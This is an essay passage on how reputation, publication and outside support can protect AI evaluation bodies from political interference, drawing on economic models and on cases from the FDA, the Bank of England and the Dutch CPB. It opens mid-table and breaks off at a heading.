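| 0 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
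| 1 | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 67% |

A firm institution never lapses, so a single lapse immediately reduces the public's belief that an institution is firm to zero. The public would be right to react this way, even after three years of good conduct.

Belief that an institution is firm grows faster when the tests are harder. If weak institutions passed nine times out of ten, three clean results would raise the belief from 20% to only 26%. For an evaluation body, the tests that count are adverse verdicts that somebody powerful would rather not see. A weak body would publish a favourable report on a harmless model as readily as a firm body would, so ten such reports would not change the belief. Readers can better judge a body's honesty from a list of its verdicts if the list shows which ones a developer or a minister had reason to resent.

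The assumption that a weak institution holds firm half the time is a simplification. Barro (1986), in *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, calculated how often it would choose to in a similar model with a fixed final period. If the policymaker weighs all periods equally and the public starts with a one-in-eight belief in firmness, a weak policymaker always holds firm until the last three periods. Its chance of holding firm is then 43% in the first of these, 33% in the second and zero in the last. Reputation thus gives an institution with no principles a reason to behave well for most of its life, as a law would have done. But the public learns nothing from the clean record of the early periods, because a weak policymaker would have behaved just as a firm one did. Good conduct raises the public's belief in firmness only in the last three periods, when a weak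 policymaker might cheat. The belief then rises from one in eight to one in four, and then to one in two.

Barro also found it puzzling that expected inflation doesn't fall in that last stretch as the weak policymaker's record lengthens. People grow more confident that they face a firm policymaker, but they also know that a weak one is increasingly likely to cheat, and the two effects cancel out. With b/a at 10%, people in this example expect 5% inflation in each of the last three periods, however many times they see zero. A firm policymaker therefore keeps delivering less inflation than people planned for, which is harmful. Backus and Driffill used their model to explain why attempts to bring inflation down may cause recessions.

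A new evaluation body that is honest would face a similar problem. When it reports that a model shows no serious danger, readers who expect it to soften its findings will wrongly suspect something worse, and it can't prove its honesty until it has an adverse finding to report. An established body avoids much of this problem, which is one reason politicians who rename and restaff a testing institute may do more damage than they intend.

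*The Rise, Fall and Stabilization of U.S. Inflation* (King and Lu, 2021) applies these ideas to historical data, interpreting the American record in terms of shifting regimes and evolving reputation.

### Why reputations fade when conduct is hard to see

The fall to zero after one lapse depends on everyone being able to recognise a lapse. Observers of an evaluation body usually see only its report, and a mild verdict might mean that the testers softened it, that they missed something, or that the model posed little risk. Suppose that even firm bodies publish a report that looks too soft 5% of the time, by honest error, while weak ones do so half the time. One such report then lowers an observer's belief that a body is firm from 67% to 17%, rather than to zero.

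Outsiders often can't tell whether an evaluation body made an honest mistake or cheated. That doubt protects honest bodies from ruin over a mistake, but it also gives dishonest ones a way to cheat. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) studied one long-lived player facing a succession of short-lived ones who see only a noisy signal of what it does. They proved that in the long run, this doubt destroys the long-lived player's reputation for conduct it would not choose for its own sake.

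A numerical example illustrates their argument. Suppose firm bodies look too soft in 10% of their reports, while a weak body that sometimes softens its findings looks too soft in 30%. If readers are 50% sure that a body is firm, one soft-looking report lowers their confidence to 25%. If they are 99% sure, it lowers their confidence only to 97%, because they attribute the report to chance. Each small lapse therefore does less damage to a body with a better reputation, which gives a weak body with an excellent reputation an incentive to soften some reports. But readers who keep count will notice that soft-looking reports appear three times as often as they would from a firm body, and after about thirty reports their confidence will typically have fallen from 99% to 50%. A body that publishes ten reports a year could rely on its old reputation for about three years.

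Cripps and colleagues noted that the result depends on imperfect observation. If the public can see every departure from the promised conduct, a single one can trigger a lasting punishment, and a reputation can survive indefinitely. They also argued that a realistic model needs something that keeps renewing the public's uncertainty about the institution's character, such as the possibility that it changes over time. An evaluation body changes in this way whenever its senior staff turn over. New leaders have to show they can be trusted, which gives readers a reason to keep checking.

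The main concern with an evaluation body is therefore small lapses, such as changing "likely" to "possible" or moving a caveat into the first paragraph. No single lapse would justify a resignation or news coverage. Outsiders could detect them only by comparing many reports with the underlying test results, which the body might not publish.

Outsiders can learn even less when a body can remove an awkward report. Pei's *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) models a firm that can cheaply erase evidence of its bad conduct, as an online seller does by paying a customer to withdraw a complaint. Buyers see only the remaining records and can't tell how many are missing. Honest sellers never erase anything, but a new one with a short, clean record looks just like a dishonest seller that has deleted its bad records. Only a very long record sets them apart. Pei proved that when sellers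 can stay in business for a long time, even a small share of dishonest ones removes nearly all the reward for building a good reputation. He also cited research showing that 99.3% of eBay reviews were positive, although many buyers were dissatisfied.

A testing institute that decides which reports to release after finishing its evaluations is in the position of Pei's seller. Readers may admire thirty published verdicts that all proved correct without knowing that the institute withheld ten others. If it announced each evaluation at the start, readers would notice a missing report as easily as a bad one.

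When people act on a warning, they can also lose the chance to find out whether it was right. *Reputation without a Control Group* (Lashkery and Lukyanov, 2026) studies an adviser who warns that a project will be difficult. If the team uses the standard method anyway, the result reveals whether she was right, and a failure counts in her favour. If the team believes her and uses the safer, more expensive method, the project succeeds whether or not she was right, so the result reveals little. An adviser of low ability can therefore keep her reputation for a long time, because people who follow her advice don't discover that it is poor. Similarly, when a developer strengthens a model's safeguards after an institute's warning and no disaster follows, nobody can tell whether the institute prevented a disaster or there was no danger.

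### Why an honest adviser may shade a warning

Concern for reputation has improved the body's behaviour in the cases so far, but Morris (2001) showed in *Political Correctness* that it can also make an honest adviser less truthful. In his opening example, an unprejudiced social scientist concludes that affirmative action is an ill-conceived way to tackle racism. If she says so, the policymaker may decide that she is racist and discount all her later advice. She might therefore recommend the policy against her own judgement, only so that he will listen to her next time.

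In Morris's model, the adviser receives an imperfect signal about which of two situations is true, and the decision-maker acts on what she tells him. She either wants what he wants or is biased and hopes to push him in the same direction whichever situation is true. He learns the truth after he acts and revises his opinion of her before consulting her again.

Suppose a minister suspects some AI testers of exaggerating danger but is 80% sure that a particular tester is unbiased. An unbiased tester judges a model correctly three times out of four, and a biased one always reports danger. Morris's formulas then give these results.

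| Verdict | What later proves true | Minister's belief that the tester is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | The model was dangerous | Falls to 75% |
| Dangerous | The model was harmless | Falls to 50% |
| Not dangerous | Either | Rises to 100% |

A warning lowers the minister's trust in the tester even when it proves correct, because a tester biased toward finding danger would have issued it too, while a reassuring verdict raises that trust even if it proves wrong. An honest tester who wants the minister to listen to her next year therefore has a reason to play down a danger she has found this year.

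Morris also proved that if the adviser cares enough about future decisions compared with the present one, she conveys no information. She gives the safe answer whatever she has seen, and the decision-maker, knowing this, ignores it. This outcome is certain only when the present decision matters relatively little, so concern for reputation should not silence a tester who has found something catastrophic. The danger is that an institute will treat each verdict as minor compared with the influence it hopes to keep. Concern for reputation can also help, by making a biased adviser moderate her advice.

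The direction of the distortion depends on what the audience suspects. A public that thinks testers are too close to the industry gives them a reason to sound tougher than the evidence warrants. Chen and Ishida (2014), in *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*, likewise found circumstances in which unbiased experts take the unpopular side to protect their reputations. An evaluation body may face opposite suspicions at once, from ministers who fear alarmism and campaigners who fear capture by industry. Morris noted that such suspicions can cancel out and leave experts honest when they have only two messages to choose from. On a finer scale, he noted, the messages bunch in the middle, so a body that rates danger from one to five would have a reason to favor three.

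These results apply to "soft" information, meaning expert judgement that the adviser cannot prove. Morris observed that concern for reputation could keep an adviser truthful if she could show afterwards what she had seen. A recording of a model breaking into a mock network is hard evidence, while an opinion that future models may escape human control is soft. Secrecy turns hard evidence into soft information, because outsiders have to trust the judgement of an institute that can't publish its evidence about a pathogen. Letting a few independent experts with security clearance see the evidence would help, as they could check whether the verdict follows from it. Morris also thought that honest advisers would be more likely to distinguish themselves from biased ones if they valued telling the truth for its own sake, which is a reason to hire scientists with strong professional norms.

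### A superior who can silence the body

In each of these models, the party with a reputation controls its own conduct. Barro and Gordon's policymaker sets inflation, and Morris's adviser chooses her own words. Barro noted that since everybody in his model agrees on the objective, "there is no principal-agent problem", the conflict between a superior and someone who acts on their behalf but wants something else. The models show how a body can resist its own temptation to soften a verdict, but they don't include a minister who can edit the report, withhold it or dismiss its author. Martín Redrado resisted in Argentina in 2010 and lost his post within a month.

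Kartik and colleagues include a superior who can dismiss the officeholder, but that superior wants the officeholder to work hard. A minister who would rather not hear that a popular AI model is dangerous wants the testers to work less hard, and would see a record of candid verdicts as a reason to replace them.

In two recent models of AI governance, users' trust gives a regulator a reason to do its job, but these models also leave out the politician who can stop it. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation* (2025) describes a game between users, developers and regulators. Regulators choose whether to enforce the rules, and users can trust AI systems only when the regulators' reputation is good. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can investigate the regulators, and cites an earlier finding that effective regulation required users to base their trust on how effective regulators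 were.

When a ministry can override an AI testing institute, the institute may suffer for promises the minister breaks. If the ministry tones down a report and readers later find out that it was too mild, they may blame the testers, whose name is on the cover. The minister then keeps the benefit of the softer wording while the institute loses trust. The testers' patience and principles don't affect the minister's choice. The minister faces different temptations, may not look past the next election, and has a reason to hold back only if overriding the testers is politically damaging.

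## How can an agency's reputation restrain the politicians above it?

Overriding an agency damages a politician only if people outside the government value the agency's work and are ready to object. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2001) studied how agencies win that support by comparing US government departments between 1862 and 1928. He asked why the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture came to shape national policy themselves, while the Interior Department's irrigation programme failed to. None of these departments had legal independence, and the president could dismiss their heads at any time.

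Carpenter used "autonomy" to mean that officials do what they think best and politicians let them, even though the politicians would have preferred something else. An agency needs expertise that politicians can't easily find elsewhere, a reputation for good work among several audiences, and allies in those audiences who would make trouble for anyone who interfered. Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron?* (2012) summarises the evidence that parcel post, the food and drug law of 1906 and the farm advice service all began with mid-level bureau chiefs. These chiefs had built ties with groups as different as farmers, academics and businesses, and they often succeeded despite indifference or opposition in Congress.

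Politicians find it harder to dismiss a complaint as self-interested when it comes from groups that have little else in common and vote for different parties than when it comes only from an agency's own clients. Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, won support from a range of groups. From 1902 he fed borax and other food preservatives to volunteers and recorded the effects on their health. He took his findings to women's clubs, doctors and state food officials, and their campaign helped get the 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act through Congress.

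Skill alone did not restrain politicians. The Reclamation Service, which built dams to irrigate the American West, employed some of the best engineers in government. But many of the farmers who had to repay the cost of the dams resented the agency, and in 1914 Congress took control of its spending. An AI testing institute that impressed only machine-learning researchers would be similarly vulnerable to political control.

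### The four facets of reputation

Wiley's bureau grew into the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a medicine in the United States. Carpenter's later book *Reputation and Power* (2010) treats reputation as the main source of the agency's power. He divides reputation into four facets, which *Drug Kingpin*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists. Performance concerns whether the agency gets its decisions right, and technical reputation concerns whether it has the knowledge and methods to do so. Procedure concerns whether it follows the rules that law and science suggest. Morality concerns whether it shows compassion for the people its decisions affect, and whether anyone has captured it.

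The case that did most for the FDA's reputation involved all four. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The law then let a drug go on sale unless the FDA objected within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, judged the safety evidence inadequate and kept returning the application as incomplete, although the company complained repeatedly to her and her superiors. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962.

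| Facet | What Kelsey's refusal showed | What an audience might ask of an AI evaluation body |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The drug she held back had injured thousands of children abroad. | Did models later prove as dangerous, or as harmless, as the body reported? |
| Technical skill | She saw gaps in the company's evidence before anyone knew of the birth defects. | Can its testers draw out abilities that a determined attacker would find? |
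| Procedure | She relied each time on the legal requirement for adequate safety data. | Does it test every developer's models by the same published method? |
| Morality | She put patients first and did not yield to the company. | Does it take money or favours from the companies it tests? |

Outsiders could check Kelsey's judgement because the drug had been sold in Europe and Australia, where the terrible harm it did showed what she had helped prevent. Most successful warnings have no such comparison. AI developers tend to release a model in many countries at once, so an evaluation body whose warning delays a release will seldom have evidence from another country that it was right.

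Even so, few Americans had heard of Kelsey until July 1962, when *The Washington Post* ran a front-page story about her. Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, a former FDA employee's essay on Carpenter's book, recounts that Senator Estes Kefauver's subcommittee leaked the story to the reporter because a drug reform bill, which the FDA had helped to draft, was failing in Congress. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and by October Congress had given the FDA power to demand proof that drugs work. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette that no event had been more vivid in building the agency's reputation (*Peering into gearworks of FDA*, 2010). Kelsey's judgement gave the agency almost no political strength until the public learned of it.

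Audiences care about different facets of an agency's reputation, and an agency that pleases one audience can lose the trust of another. In the 1980s, AIDS and cancer patients attacked the FDA's moral reputation because its careful reviews kept experimental drugs from dying people. Carpenter thought this did more to change the agency's behaviour than businesses' complaints about delay. From 1992 the FDA charged companies a fee for each application, which paid for faster reviews but led critics to suspect that it was beholden to the industry. Poor performance can also damage an agency's reputation. The FDA was slow to act on evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks, and the share of Americans who rated its work on drug safety and efficacy as good or excellent fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006, two years after the scandal.

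The FDA also had advantages that AI evaluators lack. Carpenter separates the FDA's power to give orders, such as telling a company to recall a drug, from its power to keep drugs off the market. Kelsey used the second, which Congress had granted in 1938. Without it, she could have raised concerns but not blocked a drug. Carpenter considers a third power the most important, the power to define the terms that everyone else used, including what counts as "efficacy" and which phases a clinical trial goes through. No statute had explicitly granted it. An evaluation body with no authority over releases could still gain this third power if developers and legislators adopted its definitions of a dangerous ability.

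### Putting a price on interference

Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) models a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The government keeps the legal right to override or dismiss the banker, but suffers a fixed loss if it does so. In ordinary times the disagreement is too small to justify that loss, so the banker decides freely. When a severe shock hits the economy, the government would gain more by overriding the banker than it would lose. The banker foresees this and gives way just enough to prevent an override.

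Invented numbers illustrate the model. Suppose the government's displeasure equals the square of the gap, in percentage points, between the inflation rate it wants and the one it gets, and that overriding the banker carries a penalty of 4. The banker prefers 2%. In an ordinary year the government wants 3%, so its displeasure is 1 and the banker stays at 2%. In a deep recession it wants 7%. Staying at 2% would cause displeasure of 25, so the banker moves to 5%, where displeasure is exactly 4 and the government gains nothing by overriding. If the penalty were 16, the banker would move only to 3%. Quadrupling the penalty doubles the gap the government will tolerate.

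The government never overrides the banker in this example, so if a government has never overridden an AI evaluation body, that could mean either that nobody wanted to interfere or that the testers gave way first. Lohmann regarded the banker's flexibility as a merit, because good monetary policy should respond to a disaster. That flexibility suits decisions about whether to release a model but not findings about its dangers, since a model is no less dangerous when a minister badly wants to release it.

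Lohmann's government chooses the cost of an override when it designs the bank. An evaluation body with no statute has to rely on the cost that the public and its representatives impose, and this depends on what they know and whom they believe. A rough inequality brings these together. It is an illustration invented for this purpose and does not come from the research literature. Officials override a verdict when

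G > v × r × K

Here G is what the politicians gain by overriding the agency's verdict, v is the chance that the verdict becomes known, and r is how strongly the public believes the verdict is right, from 0 to 1. K is the political damage they suffer from overriding a verdict that everybody knows about and believes. Suppose G is 30 and K is 100.

| Situation | v | r | Expected cost (v × r × 100) | Result when G = 30 |
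|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted body publishes its verdict | 1 | 0.8 | 80 | Officials hold back |
| A trusted body reports in private, and leaks are rare | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | Officials override |
| A body that everyone believes reports in private | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | Officials override |
| A little-known body publishes its verdict | 1 | 0.2 | 20 | Officials override |
| A trusted body's private report has an even chance of leaking | 0.5 | 0.8 | 40 | Officials hold back |

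Reputation cannot protect a verdict that nobody sees. When v is 0.1, the expected cost is only 10 even with perfect trust, and when r is 0.8, v must be at least 0.375 for reputation to protect the verdict. For an edited report, v is the chance that the original wording comes out, which may be small even if the edited version is on every newspaper's website. Publication is not always enough either. If G rises to 90, officials override even the trusted, published verdict, as one would expect from Lohmann's model.

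The cost also depends on who trusts the body. Suppose a minister's supporters and opponents are equally numerous and can both punish the minister, but supporters account for 80 of the 100 points of K because theirs are the votes at risk. If both groups believe the verdict with r at 0.5, overriding a published verdict has a cost of 50 and the minister holds back. If opponents believe it at 0.9 and supporters at 0.1, average trust is the same, but the cost falls to 26 and the minister overrides. This is one way to understand Carpenter's emphasis on varied audiences. An AI institute favoured by one party may lose its protection against the other, even as it gains admirers.

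The inequality treats its terms as separate, but in practice they affect one another. Journalists are more likely to pursue a leak from a famous body, so a better reputation can also raise v. Dismissing a director may draw attention to the report the minister wanted to hide. Officials can misjudge any of these numbers, and nobody has measured them for a real agency.

### Studies of regulators

Political scientists have not tested this inequality, but they have checked how far the law protects regulators in practice. From the 1990s on, Western European countries set up many agencies to oversee markets such as telecommunications, energy and finance, usually outside ministers' direct control. Researchers scored these agencies' statutes much as others had scored central bank charters.

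Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, compared 16 such regulators using fuzzy-set analysis. This method gives each agency a score between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs to a category such as "legally independent", and the researcher then looks for consistent patterns in the scores. Maggetti found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. An agency could be much more independent in practice than in law, and strong legal protection did not guarantee independence in practice.

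Maggetti judged agencies' actual independence from politicians by factors such as how often staff moved to and from politics, how often they were in contact with politicians, and who influenced the budget. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti 2010) plots the results. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority had more freedom in practice than on paper, while the Dutch telecoms regulator and Sweden's financial regulator had less. Legal independence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in actual independence. Older agencies tended to be freer from politicians, as did legally independent agencies in countries with many veto players, meaning parties or institutions whose agreement a government needs before it can act.

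A larger study, however, found that agencies with stronger legal protection were more independent in practice, after accounting for the number of veto players and the strength of the rule of law (roughly, how far officials and citizens obey the law). *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) covered the terms of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in 17 countries. It combined two measures from central bank research, the turnover of heads and their replacement soon after a change of government. The average agency replaced its head about every five years.

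Legal protection had a modest effect. A typical difference in it went with a rise of about 0.2 on a scale where agencies typically differed by 0.8. A typical difference in the rule of law, about the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, had by far the largest effect. After the 2004 election, the Greek government replaced the entire board of its financial markets regulator. Hanretty and Koop calculated that for this regulator to become as independent as Germany's, Greece would need to become as law-abiding as Norway and also give the regulator one of the strongest statutes in the sample.

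For *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, Ennser-Jedenastik (2016) searched annual reports, press archives and biographies for the party ties of people appointed to the top of more than 100 agencies in 16 countries between 1996 and 2013. In his main analysis of 684 appointments, adjusted for factors such as an agency's size, age and country, the chance that an appointee had ties to a governing party rose from 3% at the agencies with the least legal independence to more than 25% at those with the most. The odds were nearly three times as high for chief executives as for other senior posts.

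His explanation is that ministers who cannot give an agency orders look for a head who will do what they want without being told. The data cannot prove this, because governments might also grant more independence to agencies where they already expect to appoint their allies. He reduced that problem by comparing agencies within the same country.

These findings are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Hanretty and Koop count a loyal party member who serves a full term under a strong statute as a sign of independence, while Ennser-Jedenastik counts the same person as a sign of political influence. Protection from dismissal makes the initial appointment matter more, as it does for central bank governors. Maggetti's result is also compatible with a modest average effect, because a factor can make an outcome more likely without being necessary or sufficient for it, as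 smoking does with lung cancer. His data cover only 16 agencies, so they are consistent with anything from no link between law and practice to a strong one.

Comparisons between countries can also hide the law's effect. Before any adjustments, Hanretty and Koop found almost no correlation (0.03) between legal and actual independence. This is probably because governments with a poor record of leaving agencies alone have more need of a strict statute to reassure investors, so strong laws tend to appear where officials respect them least. Outside enforcement can partly make up for officials' lack of respect for the law. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni, 2022) found that legal action by the European Union, or the threat of it, had significantly limited European politicians' attempts to take powers back from regulators.

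None of this research measures reputation directly. Maggetti's finding about older agencies fits the idea that reputation builds over time, but older agencies also have more experienced staff and better connections. Hanretty and Koop found no significant effect of age, but cautioned that their data could not test it properly. The closest evidence comes from Maggetti's later analysis of newspaper coverage in 2006 and 2007, described by Gilardi and Maggetti. The British competition regulator, which was independent in practice, had a credible image in the press. The Swiss one was also independent of politicians, but its case suggested that a regulator must also look independent of industry. That would matter to an AI institute that resists its minister but relies on developers for access.

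### The FDA and emergency contraception

Politicians overrode the FDA, despite its strong reputation, in a dispute over the contraceptive pill Plan B. Women take the pill after unprotected sex, ideally within a day, so the time it takes to get a prescription matters. In December 2003 the FDA's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 to let pharmacies sell it without a prescription at any age, and agreed unanimously that this would be safe. The agency's leaders refused. In 2009 federal judge Edward Korman found that they had bowed to pressure from George W. Bush's White House. He sent the case back to the agency because it had new leaders whom he expected to assess the evidence fairly.

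The next intervention was public. On 7 December 2011 the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, announced that her agency had been ready to approve a one-pill version for sale to all ages, but that Kathleen Sebelius, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, had ordered her to refuse. Hamburg said FDA scientists had found the pill safe and effective for adolescents, and that she agreed. No cabinet member had publicly overruled the FDA before. Sebelius's reason was that the manufacturer's studies did not cover the youngest girls who could become pregnant, and President Barack Obama supported her.

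The FDA's legal position was weak. RAPS's *Federal Judge Orders FDA to Make Plan B* reports that Hamburg herself acknowledged that Congress had given the Secretary authority over such decisions. Everyone could see the verdict, so v was 1, and many doctors trusted the FDA's scientists. The Secretary overrode the agency anyway. G was large because an election was less than a year away, and K was small because the people most likely to object were probably supporters of the president who would not stop supporting him over this.

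The agency's record later mattered in court. Under US administrative law, a judge can strike down an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if it departs from settled practice without a good explanation. In *Tummino v. Hamburg*, decided in April 2013, Korman compared Sebelius's reasons with years of FDA documents. The FDA had told the manufacturer it need not collect the data Sebelius found missing. The agency had long used results from older patients to approve drugs for younger ones, and its advisers had voted 27 to 1 that the Plan B results could be generalised to all likely users. The FDA also allowed shops to sell a diet pill meant only for adults, relying on the label to warn teenagers. Korman concluded that the Secretary's motive was "obviously political" and ordered the FDA to lift the restrictions.

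The judge's remedy depended on whom he trusted. In 2009 he had sent the decision back to the agency, but this time he refused to. According to RAPS's *Judge Demolishes FDA's Plan B Appeal*, he wrote in a later order that "the FDA is not the problem" and that another review would be futile because the Secretary had caused the rejection. The government dropped its appeal in June 2013, and the FDA approved the one-pill version for all ages that month.

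The second intervention was also undone faster. The pressure of 2004 passed through the FDA commissioner's own office, and it took a lawsuit and nearly five years to expose it fully. Hamburg published her disagreement on the day of the order, and Judge Korman ruled sixteen months later. The comparison is imperfect because he already knew the evidence from the earlier case. But her statement and the reviewers' files gave him something to weigh against the Secretary's reasons, and an agency without such a record would have had little to offer.

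AI evaluators could not easily follow the same route. The plaintiffs could challenge a formal refusal under a law that specified how the FDA should judge a drug. AISI and its American counterpart mostly issue reports, and a minister who shelves a report usually makes no formal decision that anyone can challenge in court.

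## Which bodies kept their independence with little legal protection?

A body that cannot defend its reports in court has to make politicians reluctant to suppress them. Three economic institutions did this for years: the Bank of England before 1997, the Dutch bureau that estimates the cost of election promises, and the US Congressional Budget Office. Politicians could have overruled them, reorganised them or replaced their leaders almost at will. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility is established by statute, but a government bypassed it anyway.

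### The Bank of England, 1993 to 1997

Until May 1997 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, set interest rates. The Bank of England could only advise, usually in secret, and the Treasury had been legally able to direct it since 1946. In September 1992 currency traders forced the pound out of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, a system of nearly fixed exchange rates, and the Chancellor, Norman Lamont, lost the exchange-rate commitment that had guided his policy. In October he announced a target of 1% to 4% for annual inflation. He also invited the Bank to publish a quarterly assessment of his progress.

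The Bank of England published its first *Inflation Report* in February 1993. In each issue the Bank forecast inflation up to two years ahead, named the main risks and compared its earlier forecasts with what had happened. From August 1993 the Treasury received the text only after the Bank had finished it, so officials could not edit it. The May 1994 *Inflation Report* included a box on the mixed track record of the Bank's short-term projections. The Independent's *Tasting blood at the Bank* noted that the Bank had been too gloomy about short-term inflation in four of its first five reports, and raised the possibility that the Bank was acting tough to improve its reputation.

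Lamont's successor, Kenneth Clarke, told Parliament in April 1994 that he would publish the minutes of his monthly meetings with the Governor, Eddie George, around two weeks after the following meeting, according to Hansard's *Bank of England Governor*. The previous delay was thirty years. The Independent's *Bank wins victory for openness* reported that the first minutes showed Clarke had cut rates that February although George believed the move "would run a risk of higher inflation and some loss of credibility". From then on, a chancellor who rejected the Bank's advice knew that the public would find out within weeks.

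The hardest test came on 5 May 1995. The pound had been falling, which makes imports more expensive, and George asked to raise interest rates by half a percentage point. Clarke refused. He met reporters the same day without George and described some of George's arguments as well as his own. A week later the Bank forecast inflation of 3% in two years' time, above the 2.5% or less that the government had promised. The Bank of England's *Operation of monetary policy* (1995) records that Clarke's decision surprised the markets. Sterling fell to a new low against a basket of currencies and yields on long-dated government bonds rose, although the reaction then steadied.

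Clarke turned out to be right. Growth slowed, and by September George accepted that the rise was no longer needed. The Independent's column *No big gestures please, Ken* said that being both ignored and wrong had damaged the Governor's credibility. George played down the dispute as a "narrow difference of judgment" in the Bank of England's *Monetary policy realities* (1995). Publication of the reports and minutes continued, and in June 1996 the Bank was again on record as opposing a rate cut that Clarke made.

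Clarke answered the Bank's advice openly and left its text alone, so his refusal was ordinary politics rather than an override. He had promised George not to censor the *Inflation Report* but had kept the right to disagree with it. Breaking that promise would probably have harmed him more than the public quarrel did, because investors who lent to the government would have suspected that he meant to let inflation rise.

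Economists can estimate how much inflation those investors expected by comparing yields on ordinary government bonds with yields on bonds whose payments rise with prices. Most of the figures below come from Haldane's *Targeting Inflation* (2000).

| Date | Inflation that bond investors expected |
|---|---|
| Early September 1992 | About 4.5% a year |
| End of September 1992 | 6% ten years ahead, 7% twenty years ahead |
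| Late 1992 to 1995 | Around the top of the 1% to 4% target range |
| Early May to late July 1995 | Up from 4.4% to 4.9% ten years ahead |
| 6 May 1997 | Down half a percentage point in a day |
| Around 1999 | About 2.5%, the target |

*Asset price reactions to RPI announcements* found that long-term bond yields reacted less and less to inflation news over four years of published advice, a sign that credibility was improving, but that markets never found the framework fully credible. *Bringing inflation under control* attributes this to people's belief that the government could always cut rates before an election.

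Gordon Brown, the new Labour Chancellor, announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates itself. Spiegel's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Expectations* treats this as a natural experiment. For the longest bonds he studied, expected inflation fell by 0.34 percentage points in a day and 0.60 in two weeks. He thought the true effect was probably larger, because some investors had already expected Labour to make the change. Posen objects that a country's financial lobby explains both its laws and its low inflation, but a lobby's opinions can hardly have changed in two weeks, so the promised law seems to have had an effect of its own. Part of that effect may still come from what investors learned about Brown, since a chancellor who gives up control of interest rates is unlikely to want high inflation.

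The Bank's record of openness made the reform easier to defend. Brown could point to a public target, published forecasts and a history of explaining decisions, and he argued that this openness would keep an independent bank accountable. According to *Gordon Unbound* (2012), the government also wanted to signal competence and impose discipline on its own side by taking a contentious issue out of party politics.

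Luck may also have made the Bank look more effective than it was. Inflation averaged 2.8% in the five years after Lamont's announcement, but Mervyn King, then a senior official at the Bank, warned in *The inflation target five years on* (1997) against confusing correlation with causation when inflation was falling around the world. In *MPC Two Years On* (1999), he partly credited cheaper imports and the spare capacity left by the recession.

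### The Dutch bureau that costs election promises

The CPB Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis, which the Dutch government founded in 1945, is part of the Ministry of Economic Affairs. It is publicly funded, and ministers choose its director. Bos and Teulings (2011), in *Evaluating election platforms*, nevertheless call it fully independent in the content of its work. Coen Teulings was its director at the time, so this is an insider's view. Bolhuis describes the best-known part of that work, the costing of election programmes, as a product of informal rules and tradition.

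The CPB first analysed election programmes in 1986, when the three largest Dutch parties asked what their plans would do to the economy. It published the answers after the election. In 1989 it published its analysis a month before the vote, so that it could influence the campaign. By 2010 nine parties took part, holding 99% of the seats in parliament.

The CPB analyses a list of measures that each party submits, rather than its published manifesto, so parties have to turn their slogans into specific policies. Its economists estimate the direct cost of each measure. In most elections they also use a model of the economy to estimate how the whole package would affect growth, jobs and the budget, and then calculate the change in purchasing power for different kinds of household. Since 2002 they have sorted every party's spending and taxes under the same headings, so voters can compare them line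 by line.

No law compels a party to submit its plans. Bos and Teulings use the revelation principle to explain why most do. In an invented example, four parties have plans that would overspend by €0, €4 billion, €8 billion and €12 billion, and voters cannot tell which is which. If no party submits, voters assume the average for each, €6 billion, so the parties at €0 and €4 billion gain by submitting. Voters then know that the other two average €10 billion, so the party at €8 billion also gains by submitting, and voters can infer that the last party is at €12 billion. Dutch parties have behaved in roughly this way. The SGP, a small Christian party, was reluctant to take part but gave in when its direct competitor, the ChristenUnie, decided to join.

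The results matter because journalists and the parties that negotiate a governing coalition after every election read them, even though most voters never do. A party without costed plans enters those negotiations at a disadvantage. GreenLeft and the Socialist Party both joined the costing exercise when they wanted to be seen as possible parties of government. The anti-Islam PVV joined in 2010 and became the official supporter of a minority government that year, which Bos and Teulings thought would have been unlikely without the costing.

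The Dutch custom of parties submitting their manifestos to the CPB for costing nearly broke down in 2023. DutchNews' *CPB analyses eight election manifestos, public finances stable* (2023) reports that seven parties with a national following declined, and that critics called the bureau's models "neo liberal" and complained that the exercise looked only at money. One of the seven, the PVV, won the election. Together the seven took 78 of the 150 seats, and three of the four parties in the next government had refused the costing. Refusing hurts a party's reputation only if voters treat it as a bad sign, and most voters that year evidently did not.

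Parties still used the CPB, however. Ten submitted plans for the next election, in October 2025, including two that had refused in 2023 and were taking part for the first time (CPB, *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030*, 2025). The PVV did not take part. The CPB found that the programme of the VVD, a large centre-right party, would raise the poverty rate from 2.8% to 3.5% by 2030. A VVD member of parliament accepted the figure and said, "We are making different choices" (DutchNews, 2025). In 2026 the three parties forming a government, which had all submitted their programmes, also asked the CPB to assess their coalition agreement (CPB and PBL, *Analyse coalitieakkoord 2026-2030*, 2026).

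Coalition politics may explain more of this than the bureau's merits do. No Dutch party comes near a majority, so each must bargain with rivals, which is easier when they all use the same figures. In The Irish Times' *The price of going Dutch on election manifestos*, CPB economists cautioned that such an exercise has to fit local circumstances.

AI developers could face similar pressure to submit their models to an evaluation body once most of their competitors had done so. As in the Netherlands, the pressure would work only if customers or investors held a refusal against the developer.

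### The US Congressional Budget Office

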